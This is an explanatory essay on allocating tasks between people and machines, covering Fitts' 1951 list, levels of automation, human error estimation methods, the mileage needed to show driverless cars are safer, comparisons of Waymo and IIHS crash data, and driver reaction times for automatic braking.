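# Allocating decisions between people and machines where machines are measurably more reliable

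## What function allocation is, and the argument for choosing the better performer

Function allocation is the part of system design in which designers decide whether a person, a machine or both will perform each job the system must do. These jobs are called functions, and they are described without saying who or what performs them. "Hold the aircraft at 3,000 metres" is a function, and specifying that the pilot does it is an allocation. The subject developed within human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and the decision comes up in cockpits, cars, power stations, clinics and offices.

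Usability BoK's *Function Allocation*, an entry in a reference work for designers, says that allocation can depend on error rates, fatigue, costs, hazards, technical feasibility, human values, ethics and whether people want to do the job. The simplest rule ignores most of these and gives each function to whichever performer is more reliable. Reliability here means the probability of performing a stated task correctly, under stated conditions and within the time allowed. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes something close to this as the normal practice of engineering psychologists. They start from the system's goal, work backwards to the functions it needs, and predict, from tested theory or trials with simulated systems, whether automation or people would perform each one more reliably and economically.

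### Ways of dividing a job

A job can be shared between a person and a machine, as well as given wholly to either. Suppose a driver has to cross a city. With a paper map, she does everything herself. If a navigation app proposes a route, the machine is advising her. If the car steers itself along the route while she watches, ready to take the wheel, the machine is acting under her supervision. In a driverless taxi, the machine acts without supervision from anyone in the car.

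The trip contains several functions, though, and each can be allocated differently. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sort functions into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. For the driver, these are finding out where the car is and how the traffic is moving, working out how long each road will take, picking a route, and turning the wheel. An ordinary navigation app automates the acquiring and analysing almost completely, proposes a route, and leaves the steering to her.

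Within each stage the machine's share can be larger or smaller. In 1978 Sheridan and a colleague, Verplank, proposed "levels of automation" to counter what *Modeling Human–System Interaction* describes as a popular notion of the time, that a system was either automated or not. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, sets out a version with ten levels. Applied to the driver's choice of route, they look like this:

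| Level | What the computer does | Choosing a route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The driver reads a paper map |
| 2 | Presents all the options | The app draws every possible route |
| 3 | Cuts them down to a few | The app draws three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The app draws one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The app changes route when she taps "accept" |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | The app changes route after ten seconds unless she cancels |
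| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards | The app changes route and announces it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | She learns of the change if she opens the route view |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it so decides | The app announces only the changes its software rates as important |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | The car follows a route that she cannot alter |

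Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the machine tells the person. The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the largest in practice, though it looks small, because a lack of response stops counting as refusal and starts counting as consent. A driver who is too busy with a junction to look at the screen keeps her old route at level 5 but loses it at level 6.

Researchers disagree about how useful the stages and levels are to designers. Parasuraman and colleagues offer their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Critics complained that the 1978 levels gave no guidance for design, though according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the original paper was not intended to provide any. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more damaging doubt. They agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models built on human information processing may not describe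 how operators behave in complex systems, so that the models' predictions differ from real-life observations. The scheme is a handy vocabulary, and it stops people from arguing about "automation" as if it were one thing. But naming a level does not settle whether a person or a machine should do the job, which requires comparing their performance.

### The list of 1951

The best-known comparison of people and machines comes from a report on air traffic control. After the Second World War, aircraft from widely separated places were converging on the same airports at about the same time and had to land on the same runway. Controllers prevented collisions by sending some of them into holding patterns and stacks, usually moving one aircraft at a time from one altitude layer to the next, and the resulting delays occasionally ran to several hours. The US Air Navigation Development Board was planning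 new equipment and wanted to know what research on people the plans required. Ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University answered in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951). They reduced the problem to two requirements, safety and the efficient use of runways, and then asked which parts of the work people should do.

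Fitts and colleagues saw four possible kinds of future system. The first was fully automatic. The second was automatic with people monitoring it, which they distrusted because they thought people made poor monitors. In the third, semi-automatic machinery did most of the work and people performed certain critical functions. In the fourth, people stayed in control with much better computers and displays. To choose among these, the board needed to know what people and machines were each good at. Fitts and colleagues observed that a decision to develop a machine usually implies a prior judgement that it will do the job better, faster or more reliably than a person, and that few rules existed for making that judgement. Their list of 11 comparisons was a first attempt to supply some.

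| Better in 1951 | Ability | The ground given for it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting faint light or sound | The eye can pick up the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night |
| People | Perceiving patterns | An owner knows her own car in any light, from any angle, dusty or clean |
| People | Improvising | A machine tries only the kinds of solution its designer planned for |
| People | Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | People integrate what they remember with what they already know |
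| People | Reasoning inductively | Nobody had built a machine that could form a new principle from a mass of data |
| People | Exercising judgement | A controller in a novel emergency draws on cases that merely resemble it |
| Machines | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly | Even in ideal conditions a person takes over 0.1 seconds to start moving a control |
| Machines | Doing repetitive, routine work | They make fewer errors and do not get bored |
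| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it | People have difficulty in clearing their short-term memory completely |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | They can work through all the deductions from a set of postulates, once people have supplied the postulates |
| Machines | Doing many things at once | A person using his highest abilities works on one problem at a time |

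The psychologists hedged this comparison more carefully than its later reputation suggests. They compared people with "present-day machines" and wrote that any such listing had to carry the warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". In 1962 Fitts himself said that he had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list", an effort he by then considered trivial and somewhat misleading (quoted in De Winter and Dodou, 2011, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*).

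Fitts' list came to be known by the acronym MABA–MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). A 1997 review cited by de Winter and Dodou found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique of function allocation. The versions in circulation often differ from the original. Cummings gives the name "Fitts' list" to a table that compares people and machines on eight attributes, such as consistency and power output. The version in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds chemical energy to the things people detect well and drops routine work and simultaneous activity from the things machines do better.

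### What machines have overtaken

Since 1951, the balance has shifted only towards machines. Their five advantages have grown, and de Winter and Dodou put the increase in computing speed at a billionfold by 2011. By the same year, machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and statistical prediction competed with human judgement. Under certain circumstances, computers surpassed people at recognising faces and lip-reading, which both involve perceiving patterns, and at answering general-knowledge questions, which is a fair test of recalling the relevant fact at the right moment. People had therefore at least partly lost their advantage on four of the six human entries in the list. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* calls the list "obviously out of date" and says that modern sensors, as well as computers, now outpace people.

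That leaves improvisation, for which the evidence is thinner. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou still described the person's part in highly automated systems as keeping track of the bigger picture by perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising, and they thought this vindicated the list. But they were describing the jobs people held then, not testing whether a machine could have done them. Their description also predates the general-purpose AI models of the 2020s, so it records how far machines had come by 2011 and doesn't set a limit on what they can do now.

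The entries are also too coarse to be simply true or false. In 2014, Cummings judged that computer vision still lagged far behind human vision in many respects, such as when a driverless car tries to follow a traffic officer's gestures. Matching faces and reading those gestures both count as "perceiving patterns", but a machine at that time could outperform people at one and fail at the other. A designer who looks up "pattern perception" therefore learns very little about the pattern that matters to her. International meetings on the allocation problem have produced no agreed successor to the list, perhaps, as *Modeling Human–System Interaction* suggests, because sensors and computers keep getting better. Designers have to repeat the comparison for each task, using the machine that is available.

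### Jordan's objection, and a defence of the list

Jordan's 1963 article *Allocation of functions between man and machines in automated systems*, the classic attack, argued that people and machines should not be compared at all, an objection that updating the list cannot answer. Jordan granted that the facts in every version of the list were correct. But an engineer who wants to rank a driver against a steering computer, he argued, needs a scale on which both can be scored, and the available scales (speed, force, capacity, rate of error) are scales for machines. A complete description of the driver's performance in those terms amounts to a specification, and engineers can build a machine to meet it. To the extent that a man is comparable to a machine, Jordan wrote, "we do not really need him any more", and the designer will end up designing him out of the system. Jordan's own view was that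 people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible, so they complement each other rather than compete for the same job.

Fitts anticipated this in 1962, when he wrote that if we fully understood how a man performs a function, we would have a mathematical model of it and could presumably build a device to perform it as well or better. If we cannot build the device, we have learned only that there is some psychology we do not understand.

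De Winter and Dodou reply that the paradox is fallacious, because the 1951 list explicitly includes human abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with their observation, elsewhere in the same article, that machine learning has introduced inductive reasoning into computers. In the psychologist James Reason's 1987 version of the paradox, a machine should do any task we can describe exactly, and only human flexibility will serve for the rest. Neither side of the argument had allowed for machines learning a task from examples. Nobody has ever written down exactly how a person recognises a face, but engineers trained programs to do it by giving them examples. So being unable to describe how we do a task is no longer a reason to think that only people can do it.

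A narrower version of Jordan's objection still holds, and it is more useful to a designer. A comparison counts only what someone chose to measure. If our driver also notices that her passenger looks ill and turns back, a test of route choice gives her no credit, and a designer who has only the test results will not know that replacing her loses anything. Jordan's forecast about designers was also fairly accurate. Half a century later, Cummings reported that many control engineers saw the human as a mere disturbance that they could and should design out of the system, and that lists of this kind appealed to them because they wanted clear and preferably quantitative rules.

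De Winter and Dodou's main defence of the list is that it is better understood as a scientific theory than as a design method, which is how critics have judged it. On this reading, the list explains and predicts the allocations that engineers make, and should be judged by the standards for theories. They take six of these from the cognitive sciences: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. They argue that the list does well on all six. In aviation, robotics and cars, machines have mostly taken over data collection and automatic control, while people have kept diagnosis, planning and decision. Later models are more precise but narrower. One uses queuing theory to calculate how long an in-car system should wait between messages to the driver, given the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, and applies only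 to that problem.

This is persuasive as an account of what engineers do, but it isn't enough to justify a recommendation. Engineers usually automate a function when the machine surpasses the person, though the systems they built that way may not have worked better than the alternatives. De Winter and Dodou themselves confuse description with recommendation when they state the regularity as a rule that such a function "must be automated". The list also has no row for tasks that both performers do well, or that neither does well, a gap that Price, a human factors researcher, pointed out in 1985.

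### The argument in four premises

Without the list, the case for choosing the better performer is an argument about one task at a time:

1. The machine performs this task more reliably than the person does.
2. The advantage that somebody measured also holds where the machine will be used.
3. Handing over the task leaves the rest of the system unchanged.
4. Reliability is what should decide.

Therefore the machine should have the task.

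The conclusion depends on all four. If one is false, it may still be right to give the machine the task, but for a different reason.

People usually argue about the claim that the machine is more reliable, and it is easy to get this wrong by comparing different tasks. If the navigation app predicts travel times better than the driver, that is a result about analysing information. It does not show that the app is better at choosing the route, still less that a car would be better at driving it.

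A machine that is measurably more reliable in some conditions may not be in others. Cummings argues that a skilled, practised task is a good candidate for automation when uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. Keeping an aircraft on its heading, altitude and airspeed meets these conditions, which is why autopilots do it so well. Route planning meets them less often. A route planner will generally find the quickest route given the data it has, but if the data don't include an accident or a storm, that route can be poor or even impassable.

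The claim that everything else stays the same is called the substitution assumption. Dekker and Woods (2002) think the whole approach fails because of it, since automation transforms the work of the people who remain. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise hold that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. The assumption can fail in physical ways. Cummings describes driverless trucks in mines that hold their line so exactly that they wear ruts in the road, which makes driving harder for the vehicles that still have drivers. The trucks are better than people by any ordinary measure of steering, but engineers have to program some variation into them to prevent the ruts.

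Whether the more reliable performer should make the decision is partly a question of values, so experiments on performance can't settle it. A driver who takes the slower road along the river because she likes it has not made an error that a better route planner could correct. Fitts and colleagues considered cost, training, the upkeep of skills and the length of a working life as well as performance, having heard from controllers that fifteen years was a long time to last in the job. Parasuraman and colleagues rank the criteria. They put automation's effect on the performance of the people in the system first, and treat its reliability and the consequences of the resulting decisions and actions as secondary.

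## How to measure whether a machine is more reliable than a person

The first premise of the argument is the factual claim that the machine fails less often than the person on a given task. To check it, we count the failures of each and divide by the number of chances each had to fail. Making the two counts comparable takes a lot of work.

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a navigation app picks quicker routes than an experienced taxi driver. If the app made its trips at noon and the driver made his in the rush hour, the times will mostly tell her about traffic. She needs the same trips for both, or at least trips of equal difficulty. She also needs to give both the same information. A driver who loses because only the app knew about a closed bridge might well have won if somebody had told him. There is a case for letting each performer use its own sources, since that is how they would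 work in practice, but then she is testing the whole arrangement and can't credit the result to the app's choice of route. The deadline has to be the same too, because a perfect route is useless once the car has passed the turning. And failure has to mean the same thing for both. If the app fails whenever it is a minute slower than the best route, while the driver fails only when a passenger complains, the driver will look superb. (Where a performer can fail both by missing something and by raising a false alarm, a single error rate won't do, and the comparison needs sensitivity and specificity, the shares of real targets detected and of non-targets correctly passed over.)

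The evaluator also has to say which person she is comparing the machine with. The average motorist, a taxi driver with twenty years' experience, and any driver who is sober and awake are different standards, and a machine can be more reliable than one but less reliable than another.

Even a fair count of failures is misleading if it treats them all as equal. Suppose one navigation app sends 1 trip in 100 down a slow street, while a rival makes an error on only 1 trip in 10,000, but that error sends the car the wrong way up a motorway slip road. Nobody should use the rival, even though it errs a hundred times less often. The designer therefore needs the rate of severe failures as well as the ordinary error rate, and the severe failures are much harder to measure because they are rare.

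### Estimating how often people fail

Engineers measure human reliability with the human error probability, the chance that a person makes an error when performing a given task. Reliability is one minus this probability. For a common task, engineers can observe people and count their errors. If clerks mistype 30 account numbers out of 10,000, the probability is 0.003. But safety engineers care most about tasks like closing the right valve during a reactor emergency, which so few people have done that there is almost no data.

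The nuclear industry's best-known method for estimating human error rates is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst breaks the job into steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, looks up an error probability for each step in the handbook's tables, adjusts it for the working conditions, and combines the results. Combining them is difficult because one person's errors can depend on another's. Suppose an operator skips a step once in 100 times, and a colleague who checks the work misses one skipped step in ten. Together they fail once in 1,000 times. If the colleague trusts the operator, checks carelessly and misses half the skipped steps, they fail once in 200. The analyst therefore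 needs conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of the second error given that the first has happened.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is quicker. The analyst picks the generic type of task that best matches the job, takes the basic error probability for that type, and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely, such as fatigue or shortage of time. Each factor is (m − 1) × a + 1, where m is the most that the condition can multiply errors by, and a is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly it applies. Suppose two analysts apply the method correctly, without watching anyone do the task, to a job with a basic probability of 0.003 and a shortage of time that can multiply errors by up to 11. One thinks the operator would be fairly rushed, sets a at 0.4, and gets a factor of 5 and an error probability of 0.015. The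 other sets a at 0.8 and gets a factor of 9 and an error probability of 0.027.

The whole field relies on this kind of judgement. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the early methods, including THERP, for inconsistent expert judgement, too little validation against simulators and questionable psychological assumptions. In the 1980s the NRC ran a project in which experts estimated error probabilities directly and gave bounds on their uncertainty. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) reports that hazardous industries from nuclear power to rail had by then used HEART for 30 years, although its creator had little human factors research to draw on, and in some cases almost none. When researchers later searched about 35,000 papers to check HEART's basic probabilities,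 they found only 175 usable sources of data, but most of those agreed with the original values.

Estimates like these are good enough for deciding which control needs a clearer label, but they are weak grounds for handing a task to a machine. If a machine's measured failure rate on the same task were 0.02, the first HEART analyst would keep the person and the second would install the machine. Where possible, a designer does better to test people and the machine on the same cases, in a simulator if necessary, and count the failures.

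### How long a clean record has to be

A good machine may run for a long time without failing, and a short record without failures is hard to interpret. For example, driving ten miles without hurting anyone doesn't show that a new car is safe.

Let p be the failure rate that the machine has to beat. A machine whose true rate is p gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this to be small, by convention 5%, so that a machine no better than p would hardly ever produce such a record:

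(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, showing with 95% confidence that a machine's failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, because ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p and ln(0.05) is about −3. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 trials, that is about 3,000 trials. One failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, and three failures raise it to about 7.8/p. The 95% means only that a machine exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty, not that the machine has a 95% probability of being better.

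For a car, a trial can be a mile. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves have 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone. A fleet would have to cover 3/0.21, or about 14 million miles, without such a crash to show that it does better. Deaths are much rarer. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also worked out what it takes to show more than this:

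| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

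The last row assumes that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Its figures are so large because the required mileage rises steeply as the two rates get closer. Detecting a 5% improvement in deaths takes 215 billion miles. If a machine is far better than people, the difference can be detected fairly soon, which is why Waymo has statistically significant results for injuries.

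Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it publishes no separate figure for them. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. That is almost exactly the first figure in the table, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths at all, and only to a comparison with a national death rate that includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles. Waymo offers simulations instead, in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. When they put Waymo's software in the place of the driver who started each crash, it avoided them all. In the place of the other driver, it avoided 82%. This is encouraging, but it breaks the rule about using the same cases for both sides, because the researchers chose crashes in which a person had already failed. Such a sample can't contain the situations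 that people handle well and the software would not.

The 3/p rule assumes that the trials are independent and the machine doesn't change, but Waymo's total combines successive versions of its software. Cars that share software may also fail together. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new risk, and a long record from before an attack is weak evidence of how the cars would perform during one.

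Another complaint is that the rule ignores everything about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, a safety researcher argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking plenty of precautions, so we should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Suppose engineers are certain that a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice it, with both equally likely. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 89% confident that they have the safer car. The same miles would raise an initial confidence of 90% to 99%, and one of 10% to only 47%. Even with this approach, the researcher considers strong claims hard to prove and complains that people make them on far too little evidence.

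### Two comparisons of driverless taxis and human drivers

Driverless taxis are a useful test of these principles because two organisations have compared Waymo's cars with human drivers and published quite different headline figures. Waymo itself keeps a running total. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research institute, appeared as a preprint in July 2026. Both comparisons exclude motorways.

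| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Human drivers | Those in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | All those in the same urban areas |
| Overall result | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, 82% fewer injury crashes | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
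| San Francisco | 90% fewer injury crashes | 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, 76% fewer injury crashes |
| Austin | 84% fewer injury crashes | 3% more police-reportable crashes |

The strongest result is for serious injuries. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes when human drivers would have had 58. With three failures, the rule requires 7.8/0.21, or about 37 million miles, and the fleet has driven seven times that distance.

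Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes the IIHS research as independent, and the analysis is, but the data came largely from Waymo, which wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage. Two of the three authors had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. Teoh and colleagues had little choice about the mileage, because no American rule requires companies to publish it and Waymo is the only one that does so in usable detail. Outsiders can count the crashes of Waymo's competitors but can't calculate their crash rates.

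The Waymo cars in both comparisons can contact a human agent for more information in confusing situations, so the results apply to cars with remote help available. It is unknown how the cars would perform without that help.

### What counts as a crash

The 68% and 82% figures differ mostly because they count different kinds of crashes. Many police-reportable crashes only damage property, and Waymo's advantage is smaller in those. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, and Waymo reports 82% fewer.

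American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, and until June 2025 the rule covered almost any physical contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes, and a third of injury crashes, unreported. A direct comparison would therefore use a nearly complete record of driverless crashes and a very incomplete record of human ones.

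Waymo corrects for unreported crashes by raising the human crash rate. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which raises the human rate by about half. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74%. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, where the difference is large without one.

Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor incidents from the machine's count. They read the written account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. At least two of the three reviewers had to agree. Of the 372 incidents in which a Waymo car was driving itself on a public road with nobody at the wheel, they judged 25 police-reportable and 39 "maybe". To be cautious they counted both, which makes 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles,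 compared with a human rate of 4.06.

The result depends heavily on this judgement. Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate if only the 25 clear cases were counted, and 83% above it if all 372 were. A hostile reader could publish the second figure without inventing anything. There is some evidence that the judgement was sensible. Across all the companies studied, police involvement appeared in the reports for 68% of the incidents classed as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

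The human and machine crash rates should also use the same unit. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A self-driving car company's records show how many of its own vehicles crashed, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first understates the human rate by about 40%.

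Injury counts are also biased in the machine's favor, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Empty cars lower the injury count without showing that the machine drives any better, although the people who would have been inside still avoid injury. Airbag deployments provide a check, because Waymo says its airbags go off whether or not the car has passengers. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82% less common, so empty seats can't explain much of the difference.

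### Which streets

The two sources disagree most about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the rate of injury crashes for human drivers there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, more than five times as high. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the gap between the two human rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's figure would still be about three and a half times as high without it.

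Geography probably explains much of the rest. Waymo operated roughly within San Francisco itself during the study, whereas the IIHS comparison covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts, and Waymo weights the human rate towards the places where its cars drive most. Waymo's method is better because it compares like with like, and the IIHS figure of 35% probably understates the machine's advantage in the city. But the weights come from a model that Waymo uses to judge its own cars, and a factor of three and a half is a large difference to attribute to geography. Teoh and colleagues also warn that the federal estimates of human mileage for San Francisco changed dramatically in 2024, possibly because of an error. They chose the wider area mainly because it is easy to define, and they acknowledge that it doesn't match the area where Waymo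 operated.

The Austin figure is easier to explain, because it comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, when human drivers would have had 1.9. With one crash fewer, Waymo would have been 48% better than people, and with one more it would have been 55% worse. (The paper gives the difference as 3%, and IIHS's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives it as 4% because of rounding.) Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, so its figure of 84% fewer injury crashes there deserves far more weight.

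Pooling cities can also distort an overall figure, because Waymo and the public divide their driving among the cities in different proportions. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage changes the 68% only slightly, to 67%. Neither source could adjust for the time of day, and crash rates are generally higher late at night. The figures also don't cover snow, which these cities rarely get.

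### Whose mistakes the count includes

Waymo's average of 82% fewer injury crashes also varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance, a reduction of 96%. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had found the same reduction in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, when the fleet had driven only 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

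The likely reason is that a driver has only partial control over whether someone runs into him. Teoh and colleagues separated rear-end crashes by whether the Waymo car was the one striking or the one struck. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into one another, though the confidence interval for that figure just includes no difference. The Waymo car was in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle crashes of this kind.

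Waymo's totals include crashes regardless of fault, so they depend on the behavior of everyone around the car as well as the car itself. Counting only the crashes the car causes is a better measure of how often the machine itself errs, and the car does better on that measure than on the totals. Teoh and colleagues thought that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. But this count would miss any harm the car did by surprising other people, for instance by braking where no human driver would. The totals are safer to use when deciding what to put on the road because they include that harm.

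### Which human driver

Both sources compare Waymo with all drivers, including those who are drunk, texting or half asleep. That is the right standard for asking what happens if driverless taxis replace a random sample of today's driving, but a low one for asking whether the machine drives better than a person can. Teoh and colleagues regard both as legitimate research questions, and add that crashing less often than people do does not by itself make a car "safe".

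The difference could be large. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, though some crashes involved more than one of these factors, and the factors did not necessarily cause the crashes. Suppose, very roughly, that sober people do nearly all the driving and that the death rate would fall by 41% without the drunk drivers. The rate to beat would then be about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and the distance a machine would have to drive without a death to show that it beats that rate would grow from 275 million miles to about 470 million. If a city has a cheaper way of keeping drunk people from driving, the case for using a machine that beats the average driver but not the sober one is much weaker.

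Waymo uses a stricter standard in its collision-avoidance work, a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It has no crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The closest thing to a stricter comparison on real roads is a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the difference, but the study still compared Waymo with ordinary drivers.

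The human standard also changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock suggest that this was largely because of better vehicle design. A machine that beats today's drivers may therefore have to be tested again as the human record improves. For someone ordering a taxi, the relevant comparison is with the professional driver the machine replaces. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxi and ride-hailing drivers across the range of outcomes it studies, so that comparison has not yet been made on the same terms.

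## Reaction time: tasks that are over before a person can act

Some tasks allow too little time for a person to act, however skilled they are. Even the best taxi driver in the city can't brake in time for a child the car will reach in half a second.

A designer can recognise such tasks by comparing the time budget with the response time. The time budget runs from the first detectable sign of an event to the last moment at which action still helps. The response time is the time it takes to detect the sign, decide what to do, make the movement, and wait for the equipment to take effect. A driver has to notice a child in the road, decide to brake, move her foot to the pedal, and wait while the brakes engage. If these steps take longer than the budget, she can't do the job, however good her judgement is. An automatic braking system goes through the same steps except for the foot movement.

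### How long a driver takes to brake

A driver's reaction time depends mostly on whether they expect to brake. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) gives the estimates from Green's much-cited review: 0.7 to 0.75 seconds when the driver fully expects the event, 1.25 seconds for something unexpected but common, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as a person stepping into the road. According to ISDA's *Reaction Time*, a page for driving instructors, Green attributes 0.5 of the 0.7 seconds to perception and only 0.2 to movement, so moving the foot faster would save very little time.

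Surprise is hard to measure because people who agree to take part in a braking experiment already expect to brake. Johansson and Rumar, in *Driver's brake-reaction times*, stopped 321 drivers on an open highway and told them that they would hear a signal to brake within the next ten kilometres. They then tested five drivers many times, with and without such notice, to compare the two. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which draws on four braking studies, reports somewhat faster responses than Green's, with a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object on the road.

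Reaction times recorded in real emergencies vary far more. The website Visual Expert describes a 2021 study by Wood and Zhang of drivers in crashes and near-crashes. The study's two groups had mean response times of 1.60 and 2.03 seconds, with standard deviations of about 1.5 seconds, so some drivers responded very late. Wood and Zhang also found that drivers responded fastest in the most severe crashes, probably because people hurry when the danger is urgent. A person's reaction time therefore depends on the situation, and a designer who measures it in unhurried conditions will underestimate how fast people respond in an emergency.

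### A worked example

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, and the brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

v × t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the response time and a the deceleration. The braking itself takes 12 metres whoever starts it. That leaves 18 metres in which to respond, and the car covers them in 1.29 seconds, which is the time budget for avoiding the obstacle altogether. (The example treats the brakes' own delay as part of the response time.)

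| Who responds | Response time | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 0.3 s | 4 m | Stops after 16 m |
| Driver who expects to brake | 0.7 s | 10 m | Stops after 22 m |
| Driver facing a common event | 1.25 s | 17 m | Stops after 29 m |
| Surprised driver | 1.5 s | 21 m | Hits the obstacle at 24 km/h |
| Slower driver | 2.03 s | 28 m | Hits the obstacle at 46 km/h |

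A quarter of a second separates the driver who stops just in time from the one who hits the obstacle at 24 km/h.

The system's faster reaction prevents a crash only if the obstacle is between 16 and 33 metres away. Beyond 33 metres, even the surprised driver stops in time. Within 16 metres, neither can avoid the obstacle, though the system will hit it more slowly. Raising the speed to 80 km/h makes a complete stop impossible at the original distance, because braking alone then takes 31 metres. But the system would still reduce the impact speed to about 40 km/h, while the surprised driver would hit the obstacle at the full 80 before touching the brake.

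A fast responder can also use the spare time to gather more evidence. If 1.29 seconds are available, a system that responds in 0.3 seconds can keep measuring for almost a second before it has to brake, which gives it a better chance of recognizing that the "obstacle" is a plastic bag. A driver who needs 1.25 seconds to respond has to decide almost immediately.

### Automatic braking on real roads

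The largest study of automatic emergency braking comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which matched car makers' records of each car's equipment with police reports of crashes. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that the study covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, and found a reduction of up to 52% in front-to-rear crashes in newer models. People who drive well-equipped cars may differ from people who don't, but that is unlikely to explain a reduction this large.

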